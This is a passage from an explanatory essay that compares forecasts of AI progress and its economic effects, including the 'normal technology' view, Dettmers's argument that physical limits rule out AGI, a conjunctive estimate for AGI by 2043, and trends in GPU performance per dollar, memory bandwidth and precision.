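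They expect that once AI has automated most labour, the economy will reinvest its larger output in more machines and more AI. They think growth could eventually be ten or more times faster than today, though whether that is possible is a question for economic growth models. Unlike most people who forecast slow change, Erdil thinks explosive growth is likely, but only after AI has spread through the economy.

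### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had previously written a book about exaggerated claims for AI, expect slow change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and argue that a new capability has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit, before it changes the economy.

The first stage is invention, when researchers produce a new method or ability, such as a large language model. The second is application, when companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. The last is diffusion, when the technology spreads into use. Individuals have to learn what the product is good for, and organisations then have to change how they work, which may also require new laws or regulations. Learning tends to be slow but much more predictable than organisational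 and legal change. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

Claims that AI is spreading at record speed often confuse access with use. When OpenAI adds an ability to ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of people can try it immediately. But in September 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, named *AI as Normal Technology* after their essay, reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes, and the share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year. In a World Bank conference talk based on the essay, Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI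 but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Kapoor and Narayanan would expect slow economic change even if AI capabilities kept improving rapidly, so when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, they told readers not to count it as evidence for their view. They don't think self-improving AI would speed up economic change much either, because an AI that redesigned itself would still not have changed a hospital's procedures or a licensing law. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

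Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Erdil partly about causes. He thinks that AI is still bad at much of what people do and that closing the gap will take a huge amount of compute. They think that people and institutions would adapt slowly even to a very capable AI. The difference matters most once AI is good enough, because Erdil then expects automation to speed up further automation until growth explodes. Kapoor and Narayanan reject any fast takeoff and forecast no such explosion. They don't try to describe the world after their "normal" period, which would be like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

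AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, beginning with slow diffusion. History gives reasons to expect slow diffusion, but the historical examples are tools that people had to learn to use. An AI that could do a whole remote job might need little more training than a new employee. New companies could also use AI for most of their work from the start, and compete with older firms that had not reorganised. This could remove the slowest stage of diffusion in much of software, marketing or finance, but it would not remove legal limits, and it would do little in hospitals or power companies, where new firms cannot easily enter.

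### One method, two very different dates

The AI Futures Project has also extended revenue to date the automation of the economy. It started from about $20 billion of annual AI revenue, growing 4.1-fold a year, and asked when this would reach $100 trillion, roughly the whole of present world output. That is a 5,000-fold increase, so the time required is:

**log(5,000) ÷ log(4.1) ≈ 6.0 years**

If revenue doubles every six months from the end of 2025, it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Erdil's target of $20 trillion is a fifth as large, but using it would bring the date forward by only a little over a year, to late 2030.

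The result depends heavily on the assumption about growth. If the growth rate fell by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil assumes for Nvidia, going from $20 billion to $20 trillion would take nearly 40 years instead of five, and reaching $100 trillion would take about 90. Nobody has good evidence for how quickly growth will slow, so the method can produce almost any date from 2030 to the end of the century.

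Erdil has a good general reason to expect AI revenue growth to slow. An industry with $20 billion of revenue can quadruple by taking a small share of other companies' budgets, but at $20 trillion it would have to replace most of what the world pays people for remote work, including the work that is hardest for AI and that customers are least willing to hand over. Growth stays steady only if each new group of customers adopts AI as readily as the last. The obvious way to avoid a slowdown is for AI to improve faster as the industry grows, which the AI Futures Project expects and Erdil doubts.

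### Revenue in 2026

So far revenue has grown faster than either forecast. If revenue grew 4.1-fold a year from $20 billion at the end of 2025, it would reach about $46 billion by the end of July 2026, or about $44 billion with Erdil's rate of slowdown. By then Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, up from about $20 billion in 2025.

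Seven months is too short to tell a steady exponential from one that is slowing gently, because the two predictions are still so close. Nvidia's accounts are a better test, since Erdil cited them as a sign that growth was already slowing. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue grew 106% in the year to July. At an annual rate, revenue therefore rose by nearly $200 billion over four quarters, whereas the linear trend Erdil saw in 2025 would have added $80 billion. Nvidia is roughly on the path that leads to $20 trillion in eight years. However, its revenue measures what companies spend on AI, and they may be spending in expectation of demand that never comes.

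AI companies' sales are closer to a measure of useful work, and they have probably grown faster than the supply of chips. If revenue grows fourfold a year and computing power 2.5-fold, revenue per unit of compute rises 1.6-fold a year. Erdil had expected no dramatic rise in this ratio before AI automated the economy, and thought it could fall. He had also expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until then. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is uncertain, but it is evidence against this second forecast.

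### Adoption and output in 2026

The rest of the economy has changed much less. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The number of firms using AI grew by a little over a fifth while the leading companies' revenue more than doubled. Some of the extra revenue came from consumers and other countries, but much of it probably came from firms that already used AI and began to use it far more heavily. This is consistent with AI spreading quickly in a few kinds of work, especially coding, and slowly in others.

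McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found a similar contrast. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. The second measure would miss larger profits at companies that had already reported an effect, so AI's effect on profits may have grown even though the share did not. Still, the wider use of agents has not yet brought measurable gains to many additional companies.

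The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators that should move if AI is transforming the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its July 2026 update found no decisive evidence that this is happening. Six indicators, including growth in output and in productivity, showed nothing unusual, and four showed mild evidence. The two with strong evidence, the share of income going to owners of capital and the share of software and R&D in companies' assets, were already rising before modern AI. The tracker compares recent values with the older trend's 2010 level, so a trend that continues unchanged can count as strong evidence.

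These findings fit both Kapoor and Narayanan's account and Erdil's well. They are weaker evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because its early milestones concern research inside AI companies. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist for some time before its effects appeared in national statistics, especially if its owner used it mainly to build better AI.

The study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang helps explain the delay because it measures AI's effects in software development, which adopted AI early. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This could happen if, for example, writing code took 36% of the work needed for a release and the rest continued at its old speed. Writing code 2.8 times as fast would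 then reduce the total work to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77% of what it was, allowing 1.3 times as many releases. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calls such unimproved steps "weak links" and predicts that they will slow any acceleration in growth.

On these numbers, even instant, free coding would raise releases by only 56%. To raise them much further, AI would have to take over work such as testing, reviewing and deciding what to build, and companies would have to trust it with that work. Downloads in the study did not rise correspondingly, so much of the additional software may have had few users.

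## The view that physical limits rule out AGI

Dettmers agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI will matter mainly through its spread into everyday use, and that its impact is limited more by adoption than by ability. But he denies that anyone will ever build AGI. He knows AI hardware well. He teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, does research at the Allen Institute for AI, and became known for methods that let large models run in less memory by storing their numbers less precisely.

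### From the cost of moving data to the end of progress

Dettmers begins with the fact that a processor can only calculate with data that has reached it. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed for calculation, but have done much less to reduce those needed for moving data, which by his account quadruple when the distance doubles. Processors hold data in several caches, which are small memories on the chip. The caches all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data has further to travel. Memory now fills almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip capable of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but could not supply it with data fast enough to use that speed.

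If a hypothetical chip could perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and its memory delivered 10¹³ bytes a second, it would have to perform a million operations on every byte to run at full speed. A language model answering a single user performs only a few operations per byte. Answering many users at once lets the chip reuse each byte it loads, which lowers the cost per user.

Dettmers applies the same reasoning to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer processes each piece of information separately and pools information from distant parts of the text. He thinks that any useful computation has to do both, and that the transformer does them in nearly the simplest way possible. He concludes that the transformer is close to a physical optimum and that further research on it will bring diminishing returns.

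Dettmers's next premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. One reason is that resources take up space, so it gets harder to bring more of them together in one place. The other is that most new ideas in a mature field refine older ones and add little, while two independent ideas can achieve far more together than either does alone. His example is physics, where individuals once made great discoveries but experiments costing billions of dollars have still not explained dark matter.

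Dettmers says that better graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, used to offset this rising cost. He believes their performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added improvements that work only once, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and numbers stored in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. His own research looked for the best number formats, and he expects any further change to gain speed only by using more memory, or to save memory only by losing speed. (Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI disagrees. His post, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), argues that software leaves much of the capacity of today's chips unused.) Without better chips, companies would have to cover the exponential cost themselves, which Dettmers expects to become physically impossible within a year or two.

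Dettmers argues that a superintelligence would face the same limits. He says it could not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of new memory chips, and would find little left to improve in the transformer or the systems that run it. He thinks it would fill gaps in what AI can do without extending the frontier.

### What exponential costs imply

Exponentially rising resource requirements slow progress, but they stop it only if resources stop growing. If each step forward takes ten times the resources of the last and resources grow fourfold a year, each step takes about 1.7 years. If resources grow 1.5-fold a year, each step takes 5.7 years, and if they grow 3% a year, like the world economy, it takes 78. Dettmers's premise about diminishing returns is therefore compatible with decades of steady progress. To conclude that progress will halt, he also needs chips to have stopped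 improving and companies to be unable to keep buying many more of them. These are claims about industry and money that no law of computation implies.

A LessWrong commenter on *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021), a reply to an earlier Dettmers essay, adds that physical limits apply to how good a chip can be, not what it costs to make. Experience and larger factories could keep making chips cheaper after their designs stop improving.

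The premise also lacks a defined measure of progress, and an improvement that looks linear on one scale can be exponential on another. The time horizons in METR's tests have doubled every few months while the resources behind them grew exponentially, so progress by that measure has been exponential too. It is also unknown how many steps remain before AGI. If each step takes ten times the resources of the last, two steps would take 100 times today's resources, which may be affordable, while ten steps would take ten billion times as much.

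Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on whether AI's research productivity grows faster than the research needed for each improvement, and Dettmers doesn't compare the two. Suppose each improvement in AI takes ten times as much research as the one before. If every improvement also makes AI ten times as productive at research, they all take the same time. If it makes AI twenty times as productive, each takes half as long as the last and progress keeps accelerating. If it makes AI only five times as productive, each takes twice as long and progress keeps slowing. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't determine the outcome. Dettmers does give a reason to expect a slowdown, which is that manufacturing and testing chips takes time that faster thinking may not save. This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion that needs new hardware, but Yudkowsky's version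 relies on software first.

For software, Dettmers relies on his claim that no other design uses a chip much more efficiently than the transformer. He may be right, but a design that uses a chip efficiently can still learn inefficiently, and developers can change the training data, the training method or the way a model uses tools without changing the design. Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year comes from a period when most leading language models were transformers.

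Some of Dettmers's own work shows how much such changes can do. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes improving a small open model that at first solved almost none of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The model often misspelled the names of functions when looking them up. Adding a search for the nearest real name raised its score to 7%, and making sure that its commands always ended properly raised it to 14%. Similar fixes brought it to 24%, almost level with GPT-4o, a much more prominent OpenAI model. None of these fixes needed a better chip or a new architecture. Dettmers could fairly call this filling a gap, because the small model was catching up with what other models could already do. But if AI is far from human ability in many kinds of work, most of the remaining work may be filling such gaps.

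### A limit on brains

Dettmers also argues from biology. The food available to an animal limits how large a brain it can support, and he says the calories a primate eats predict its number of neurons with 99% accuracy. Cooking let our ancestors get more energy from their food. But a pregnant woman must feed two brains, and he claims her gut could not absorb enough nutrients if human brains were any larger. He concludes that human intelligence has reached a physical boundary and digital computers are close to the same kind of limit.

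Even if he is right about pregnancy, the limits on how people eat and reproduce don't apply to data centres. At 20 watts per brain, a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Energy could still constrain AI if computers need vastly more of it than brains to do the same work, or if nobody can build enough power stations, but the size of the human gut isn't evidence about either possibility.

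Dettmers made a better argument for the comparison in comments on LessWrong, about five years after an earlier essay on the brain. He argued that the brain, at 20 watts, packs far more computation into a given space than silicon ever could, because a chip that dense would overheat and be impossible to manufacture. A larger cluster of chips doesn't solve the problem, he wrote, because signals cannot travel faster than light and communication between chips eventually cancels the gain. He thought that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers, but that quantum computers might make it possible in a small window around 2035 to 2037.

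These limits are real and, unlike the argument about food, they apply to machines. But in the same comments he expected the industry to reach them "within a couple of years", after which models would not improve much. Models have improved enormously since then. The limits may be further off than he thought, but he has not shown that they would stop progress before AGI.

### How much computation the brain does

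That depends partly on how much computation a brain performs. Dettmers (2015), in *Brain vs deep learning singularity*, estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times the range that Carlsmith later gave Cotra. He pointed to evidence that the branching fibres through which a neuron receives signals, its dendrites, do a good deal of processing themselves. He therefore modelled each neuron as a small neural network. Written out, the calculation is:

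**(8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons) × (200 firings per second) × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (250 branches × 5 time steps) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s**

He called this a lower bound because it leaves out learning and most of the chemistry inside the cell. He concluded from this estimate and the limits of supercomputers that a technological singularity, or runaway machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

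*Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* argues that the formula overcounts the calculations needed. Multiplying synapses by branches assumes a separate calculation for every possible pair, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A simulation could process the synapses first and then combine their effects branch by branch, so the two numbers should be added. That reduces the total about 250-fold. The two factors of five are also unnecessary if the simulation keeps a running record of each neuron's state and updates it. Finally, most synapses have been silent for the last few hundred milliseconds, which saves roughly another factor of ten. In all, the estimate is about 50,000 times too high. The reply warns against treating the reduced figure as a new estimate of the brain's speed, because the corrections only show what is wrong with the old one.

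By Dettmers's estimate, the Nvidia chips that Erdil counted as equal to four million brains would equal only four, and AGI would be extremely expensive.

Even with better neuroscience, Dettmers's method could not show that AGI is impossible. That would require knowing the minimum computation needed for human-level intelligence, and he estimates the computation needed to imitate a brain in detail, which is enough but may be more than is necessary. A program might reach the same result by a shortcut that evolution never found. In 2015 Dettmers called it "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody understands how the brain learns. That ignorance is a good reason to doubt that we will find better algorithms, but it is just as good a reason not to be sure that the brain's are the best possible.

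### What counts as AGI

Dettmers complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area leave physical tasks out of their definitions of AGI and ignore the resources it would need. He thinks AGI should be able to do economically useful physical work, and doubts that it ever will. Robots seem to improve with data much as language models do, but data from the physical world is expensive to collect and full of complicated detail. Factories already use specialised machines that are faster and more precise than a general robot would be. He thinks most of the remaining problems aren't worth solving. For instance, nobody has automated the stitching of T-shirt sleeves, but he sees little money in it, and he would rather spend two minutes unloading his own dishwasher than have a robot do it.

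These examples don't support the conclusion well. Dettmers also says that physical work makes up the largest part of the economy. If he is right, a machine that could do most of that work would be extremely valuable. We can learn little about nursing or construction from sleeves and dishwashers, and tasks that aren't worth automating today may become so as robots get cheaper. His point about the cost of data is stronger, and Erdil also takes it seriously, as a reason for delay.

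Much of Dettmers's disagreement with shorter timelines depends on this definition. The AI Futures Project defines AGI by cognitive tasks alone, so a lack of progress in robotics would not affect its forecast. In LessWrong comments, Dettmers said that by AGI he meant a system that never makes silly mistakes that a competent person would avoid. He said he would more or less agree with the timeline of another forecaster in the thread if AGI could make such mistakes and only had to solve problems better than people on average.

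Dettmers is enthusiastic about existing AI. In January 2026, a month after saying that AGI would not happen, he published *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, in which he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He had spent eight months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly for writing, and credited it with making his first year as a professor easy. He also reported failures. He built an elaborate system to handle his email, then timed himself and found that ordinary Gmail was faster.

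The two essays are compatible, since a tool can write most of the world's text and still need people to direct it. Dettmers expects people to keep directing AI because computing power is scarce. Even an agent capable of any task could not do them all at once, so somebody would have to choose what it worked on. This is an argument for keeping people in charge of priorities, which would apply equally after AGI arrived, but it gives no reason to think that AI could not learn the work itself.

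### Does the charge of abstraction hold?

Dettmers blames these mistakes on a mixture of Oxford philosophy and Bay Area rationalism, whose ideas, he says, "live entirely in the idea space". He means people who discuss superintelligence as a thought experiment and assume that hardware will keep improving without limit.

Yudkowsky comes closest to this description, because he expected intelligence to depend far more on algorithms than on hardware. Even he reasoned from the energy use of brains and accepted that slow instruments could delay a takeoff. The charge is wrong about Cotra, who set limits on both hardware progress and spending. Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model also include limits on the supply of chips. Dettmers can argue that all these limits are much too generous, but that is a disagreement about how tight they should be.

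His explanation of why moving data takes so much time and energy is technically sound, and diminishing returns are a reasonable description of much of AI progress. Neither shows that progress must stop before AGI. If GPUs really have stopped improving and spending can't make up the difference, his argument supports a long delay. The delay would be permanent if AGI needed far more computation than the world can afford, but his argument doesn't establish that it does.

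### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Other sceptics used these physical constraints to make a numerical forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest that Open Philanthropy held to test its own views on AI. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less. A superhuman system that costs more than the workers it replaces would not qualify.

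Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the outcome into ten events. The probability of each one assumes that all the events above it have happened:

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms good enough for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
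| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% | 0.74% |
| Harm or disruption from AI itself does not delay it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

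The resulting probability is about 1 in 250, or 0.4%. The chance of avoiding all five disasters is 38%, and leaving them out would raise the total to only 1.1%. The requirement that AGI be cheap to run lowers the total most, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think hardware and software together would have to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient. Yet they think it more likely than not that somebody will find the algorithms by 2043, so they are much less pessimistic than Dettmers about whether AGI is possible.

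In the EA Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a reader objected that the case was "unreasonably conjunctive", meaning it required success at too many separate steps. Success at one step can make up for failure at another. For example, much better algorithms would need fewer chips and less electricity. The reader compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. The chance is one half, but requiring all five to be above average gives one in 32, or about 3%.

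One of the two authors answered that they had not made this mistake, because they had multiplied conditional probabilities. If good algorithms make cheap operation more likely, the 16% already includes that. They thought some of the events would be far less likely without the earlier ones.

This answers the mathematical objection, because a joint probability is always the product of conditional ones, however strongly the events are correlated. But the conditional probabilities could still be wrong, and they are hard to judge. For the fifth row, a forecaster has to imagine a world that already has the algorithms, AI labour at under $25 an hour and plenty of capable robots, and then judge whether anyone would build enough chips and power stations to use them. The potential profits would be enormous, so 46% looks low.

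The authors replied elsewhere in the discussion that an AGI cannot help build the factories needed to create it. If training the first one takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations, somebody has to produce the chips for that beforehand, with help from weaker AI at most. This is a good point about the first training run, but it applies less to the much larger number of chips needed to run AGI across the economy. Companies could build those after they had a working system to show investors, though they would still have to finish by 2043.

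They also disagreed about how fast AI could learn. The reader pointed out that people learn to drive in tens of hours, and that a company could train thousands of copies of an AI in parallel. The author gave self-driving cars as a counterexample. A program can learn the board game Go overnight because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell who won. Nobody can simulate traffic that well, so companies spend billions on test fleets and human supervisors. The example supports some delay for physical skills, but it is weaker evidence for a delay in AI research, where a computer can run many of the experiments.

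The reader also understood the paper to assume that each firing of a synapse was worth between one and ten million FLOP, and objected that GPT-3 should then have performed like a brain with about 1,000 neurons. The author denied believing this or thinking that an AI would have to simulate neurons precisely. The reader conceded being unfair on one point, because the paper did consider algorithms far more efficient than the brain, but still thought its 20% chance of a thousandfold advantage was too low.

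The author defended the low total by saying that each estimate was uncertain, ranging from 16% to 95%, and that people who expect AGI soon are the ones claiming great confidence. But ten moderate guesses can multiply to a very confident answer, and the same forecasters made all ten. If they are too pessimistic about one step, they are probably too pessimistic about others. Suppose there is an 80% chance that their numbers are right and a 20% chance that every step should be 85%. Ten steps at 85% multiply to about 20%, so the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 20%, or a little over 4%. This modest allowance for shared error makes AGI by 2043 about ten times as likely as they estimated, though still unlikely by their demanding definition.

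## How much further computer hardware can improve

Dettmers's forecast of a halt depends on his claim that GPU performance per dollar stopped improving around 2018. Chip specifications are public and analysts can estimate most prices, so anyone can check the claim. It is wrong on most measures, but more of it is correct than the headline trends suggest.

### Performance per dollar since 2018

Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit computing speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, the rate Cotra had assumed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the same rate for the period since the early 2010s, and finds that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips keep up with it. Another Epoch AI calculation weights each chip by how much companies spent on it. By that measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year from the start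 of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips took over.

Dettmers could accept all of this, because he says that the gains since 2018 came from features that manufacturers can add only once. A fairer test is to compare two chips that both have the main features. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, already had fast memory, 16-bit numbers and tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step. In Epoch AI's list of chip speeds, it performs 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Blackwell Ultra, from August 2025, performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵, about 20 times as many. After inflation, it costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100, the V100's predecessor. The V100 cost more than the P100, so the increase in price since the V100 was smaller than that,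 and performance per dollar rose by at least:

**20 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 3.6 times**

Over eight years, this amounts to a doubling at least every four and a half years. GPUs have therefore kept improving at equal precision, though perhaps much more slowly than the usual figures suggest. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, speed rose only fivefold, so a dollar may buy little more 32-bit computation today than in 2017. Dettmers is close to right about 32-bit arithmetic, but AI developers now do most of their work in other formats.

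The most recent step also fits the account of Dettmers, who predicted that gains would involve trade-offs. Blackwell Ultra scores about a third higher on performance per dollar than the Blackwell chip before it, but the two have the same 16-bit speed. Nvidia made 4-bit arithmetic faster but cut 8-bit integer arithmetic to about a thirtieth of its previous speed.

Chip prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, partly because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners as the TPU's price, while the Blackwell price includes Nvidia's large margin. Stronger competition could therefore make computation cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

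If Dettmers were completely right and performance per dollar never rose again, effective compute would still grow quickly, because most of its growth comes from spending and algorithms. At the growth rates Epoch AI measured, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and effective compute 10.7-fold, so the six orders of magnitude remaining in Davidson's model would take 5.8 years. If performance per dollar has been doubling every two and a half years, it contributes a factor of 1.32 a year to that growth. Without it, effective compute would grow 8.1-fold a year and the same gap would take 6.6 years. Even if hardware has recently contributed 49% a year, losing that contribution would add only about 14 months.

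### Transistors, circuits and shorter numbers

Smaller transistors let manufacturers fit more arithmetic circuits on a chip and run them on less energy. Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations a chip performs per second has grown about 20% a year, doubling every 3.8 years, not counting gains from tensor cores and lower-precision number formats. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic has grown faster, at 36% a year, which Epoch AI credits to larger transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Tensor cores and lower-precision formats account for about half of the overall improvement since manufacturers introduced them.

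The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before Blackwell, can run in several modes, so its specifications show how much each change adds:

| Arithmetic on the H100 | Operations per second | Compared with ordinary 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 19-bit, tensor cores | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 7 times |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 15 times |
| 8-bit integers, tensor cores | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 30 times |

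Most of the first jump comes from the tensor cores. An ordinary circuit has to fetch an instruction and two numbers for every multiplication. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications but involves only 32 input numbers, so a tensor core can use each number four times and needs only one instruction for the whole matrix multiplication. Designers can't repeat this gain once nearly all the arithmetic runs on matrix circuits like these.

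Each later step in the table comes from using fewer bits per number. The 19-bit format occupies 32 bits of memory, so switching to 16-bit numbers halves the data the chip has to carry, and switching to 8-bit numbers halves it again. Shorter numbers also need smaller multipliers. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 gives about an eightfold gain. Only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1, so this method could yield at most another factor of four.

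Even that is unlikely, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four. To make 4 bits work, chips already have to divide the numbers into small blocks and store a scaling factor for each block, so that the same 16 values can represent very small numbers in one block and large ones in another. If 16 numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor, each number takes up 4.5 bits. With fewer bits, a model would probably need more numbers to do equally well, which is the trade-off Dettmers expects.

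In 2025 Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter language model on ten trillion tokens (pieces of text), mostly in 4-bit arithmetic but with some sensitive layers at higher precision. It scored 62.58% on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained with 8 bits. This is good evidence that developers can train with 4 bits, though the largest models have many times more parameters and could have problems that this one did not. It also means that developers will soon have used up most of the gains from lowering precision. Epoch AI agrees with Dettmers that little or no room remains for shorter formats.

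Changes in numerical precision can make long-run hardware trends look better than they are. Epoch AI credits the H100 with 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. The H100 cost six times as much, which implies that it is about 100 times as fast. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, it is only about 50 times as fast. The 100-fold figure matches a comparison of the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed, so half of the gain comes from halving the precision.

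### Why memory falls behind

Arithmetic takes place across the whole area of a chip, but data from outside mostly enters along its edges. Doubling the length of each side makes room for four times as many arithmetic circuits but only twice as many connections to memory. Smaller transistors widen the gap further, because they add arithmetic circuits without lengthening the edge. The main memory is on separate chips and stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. Manufacturers have found it harder to shrink than the transistors that do arithmetic.

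According to Nvidia's specifications, memory bandwidth rose ninefold from the V100 to Blackwell Ultra, from 0.9 to 8 terabytes a second, which is less than half the increase in 16-bit speed. To stay fully busy, the V100 had to perform about 130 operations on each byte it received, and Blackwell Ultra has to perform about 310. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, finds that arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth in every Nvidia generation since 2020. Memory now accounts for nearly two-thirds of what an AI chip's components cost, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These figures support what Dettmers says about moving data.

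AI systems still appear to be getting better at moving data. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of how well chips run AI models, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A given amount of arithmetic therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

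Much of this comes from connecting chips more closely. Nvidia joins 72 Blackwell Ultra chips in one rack so they can share data quickly. In a post on its developer site, the company claims that such a rack runs up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as its H200 chips. This is a vendor's best case, but the new chip is only about two and a half times as fast as an H200 in 16-bit arithmetic, so most of any gain that large must come from something other than faster 16-bit arithmetic. Dettmers himself called rack-level design critically important, but he expected its gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. There is no sign of that yet in the 2026 figures.

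### Fu's reply and the limits of better utilisation

A chip's listed speed assumes that every arithmetic circuit is busy all the time. In December 2025 Dan Fu replied to Dettmers that real use falls far short of this. According to his figures in Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of the available arithmetic capacity, and running a trained model often uses less than 10%.

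These percentages cap the gains from better software. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would make training five times as fast on the same chips. At Epoch AI's rates, this equals about six years of improvement in performance per dollar, or 15 months of growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. No real program reaches 100%, because chips have to wait for data and for one another. Reaching 50% would be a large achievement and would make training 2.5 times as fast.

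Most of the 20-fold gain that would come from raising utilisation from 5% to 100% when running models is out of reach. To produce each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, which at 8 bits is two operations for each byte read. A Blackwell chip can perform about 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it would have to serve around 300 users at once to stay busy. These users can share each read of the parameters, but each conversation also has its own stored context, which the chip has to read separately. With long conversations, the chip may spend most of its time reading these contexts. Better software can recover some of the unused capacity but not all of it, because low utilisation is partly caused by limited memory speed.

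Progress since then suggests that Fu was right about the room for improvement. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* relays Nvidia's report that new software raised training speed on Blackwell Ultra from 1,088 to 1,648 trillion operations a second per chip between November 2025 and June 2026. Utilisation reached about two-thirds if those runs used 16-bit numbers, or about one-third if they used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia also reports that, within a few months, software alone quadrupled the amount of text an earlier Blackwell system produced per megawatt. Nvidia chose and tuned these tests, so ordinary users probably gain less.

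Fu also argued that the models of late 2025 were poor evidence of what the newest chips could do, because developers had trained them on older ones. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Fu's argument is a good reply to anyone who saw a plateau in the models of 2025, but it only shows that the benefits of existing hardware arrive late, not that the next generation of chips will be much better. Higher utilisation, like the features on Dettmers's list, is a one-off gain.

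### The minimum energy of computation

The most general limit on hardware comes from thermodynamics. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is:

**k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules**

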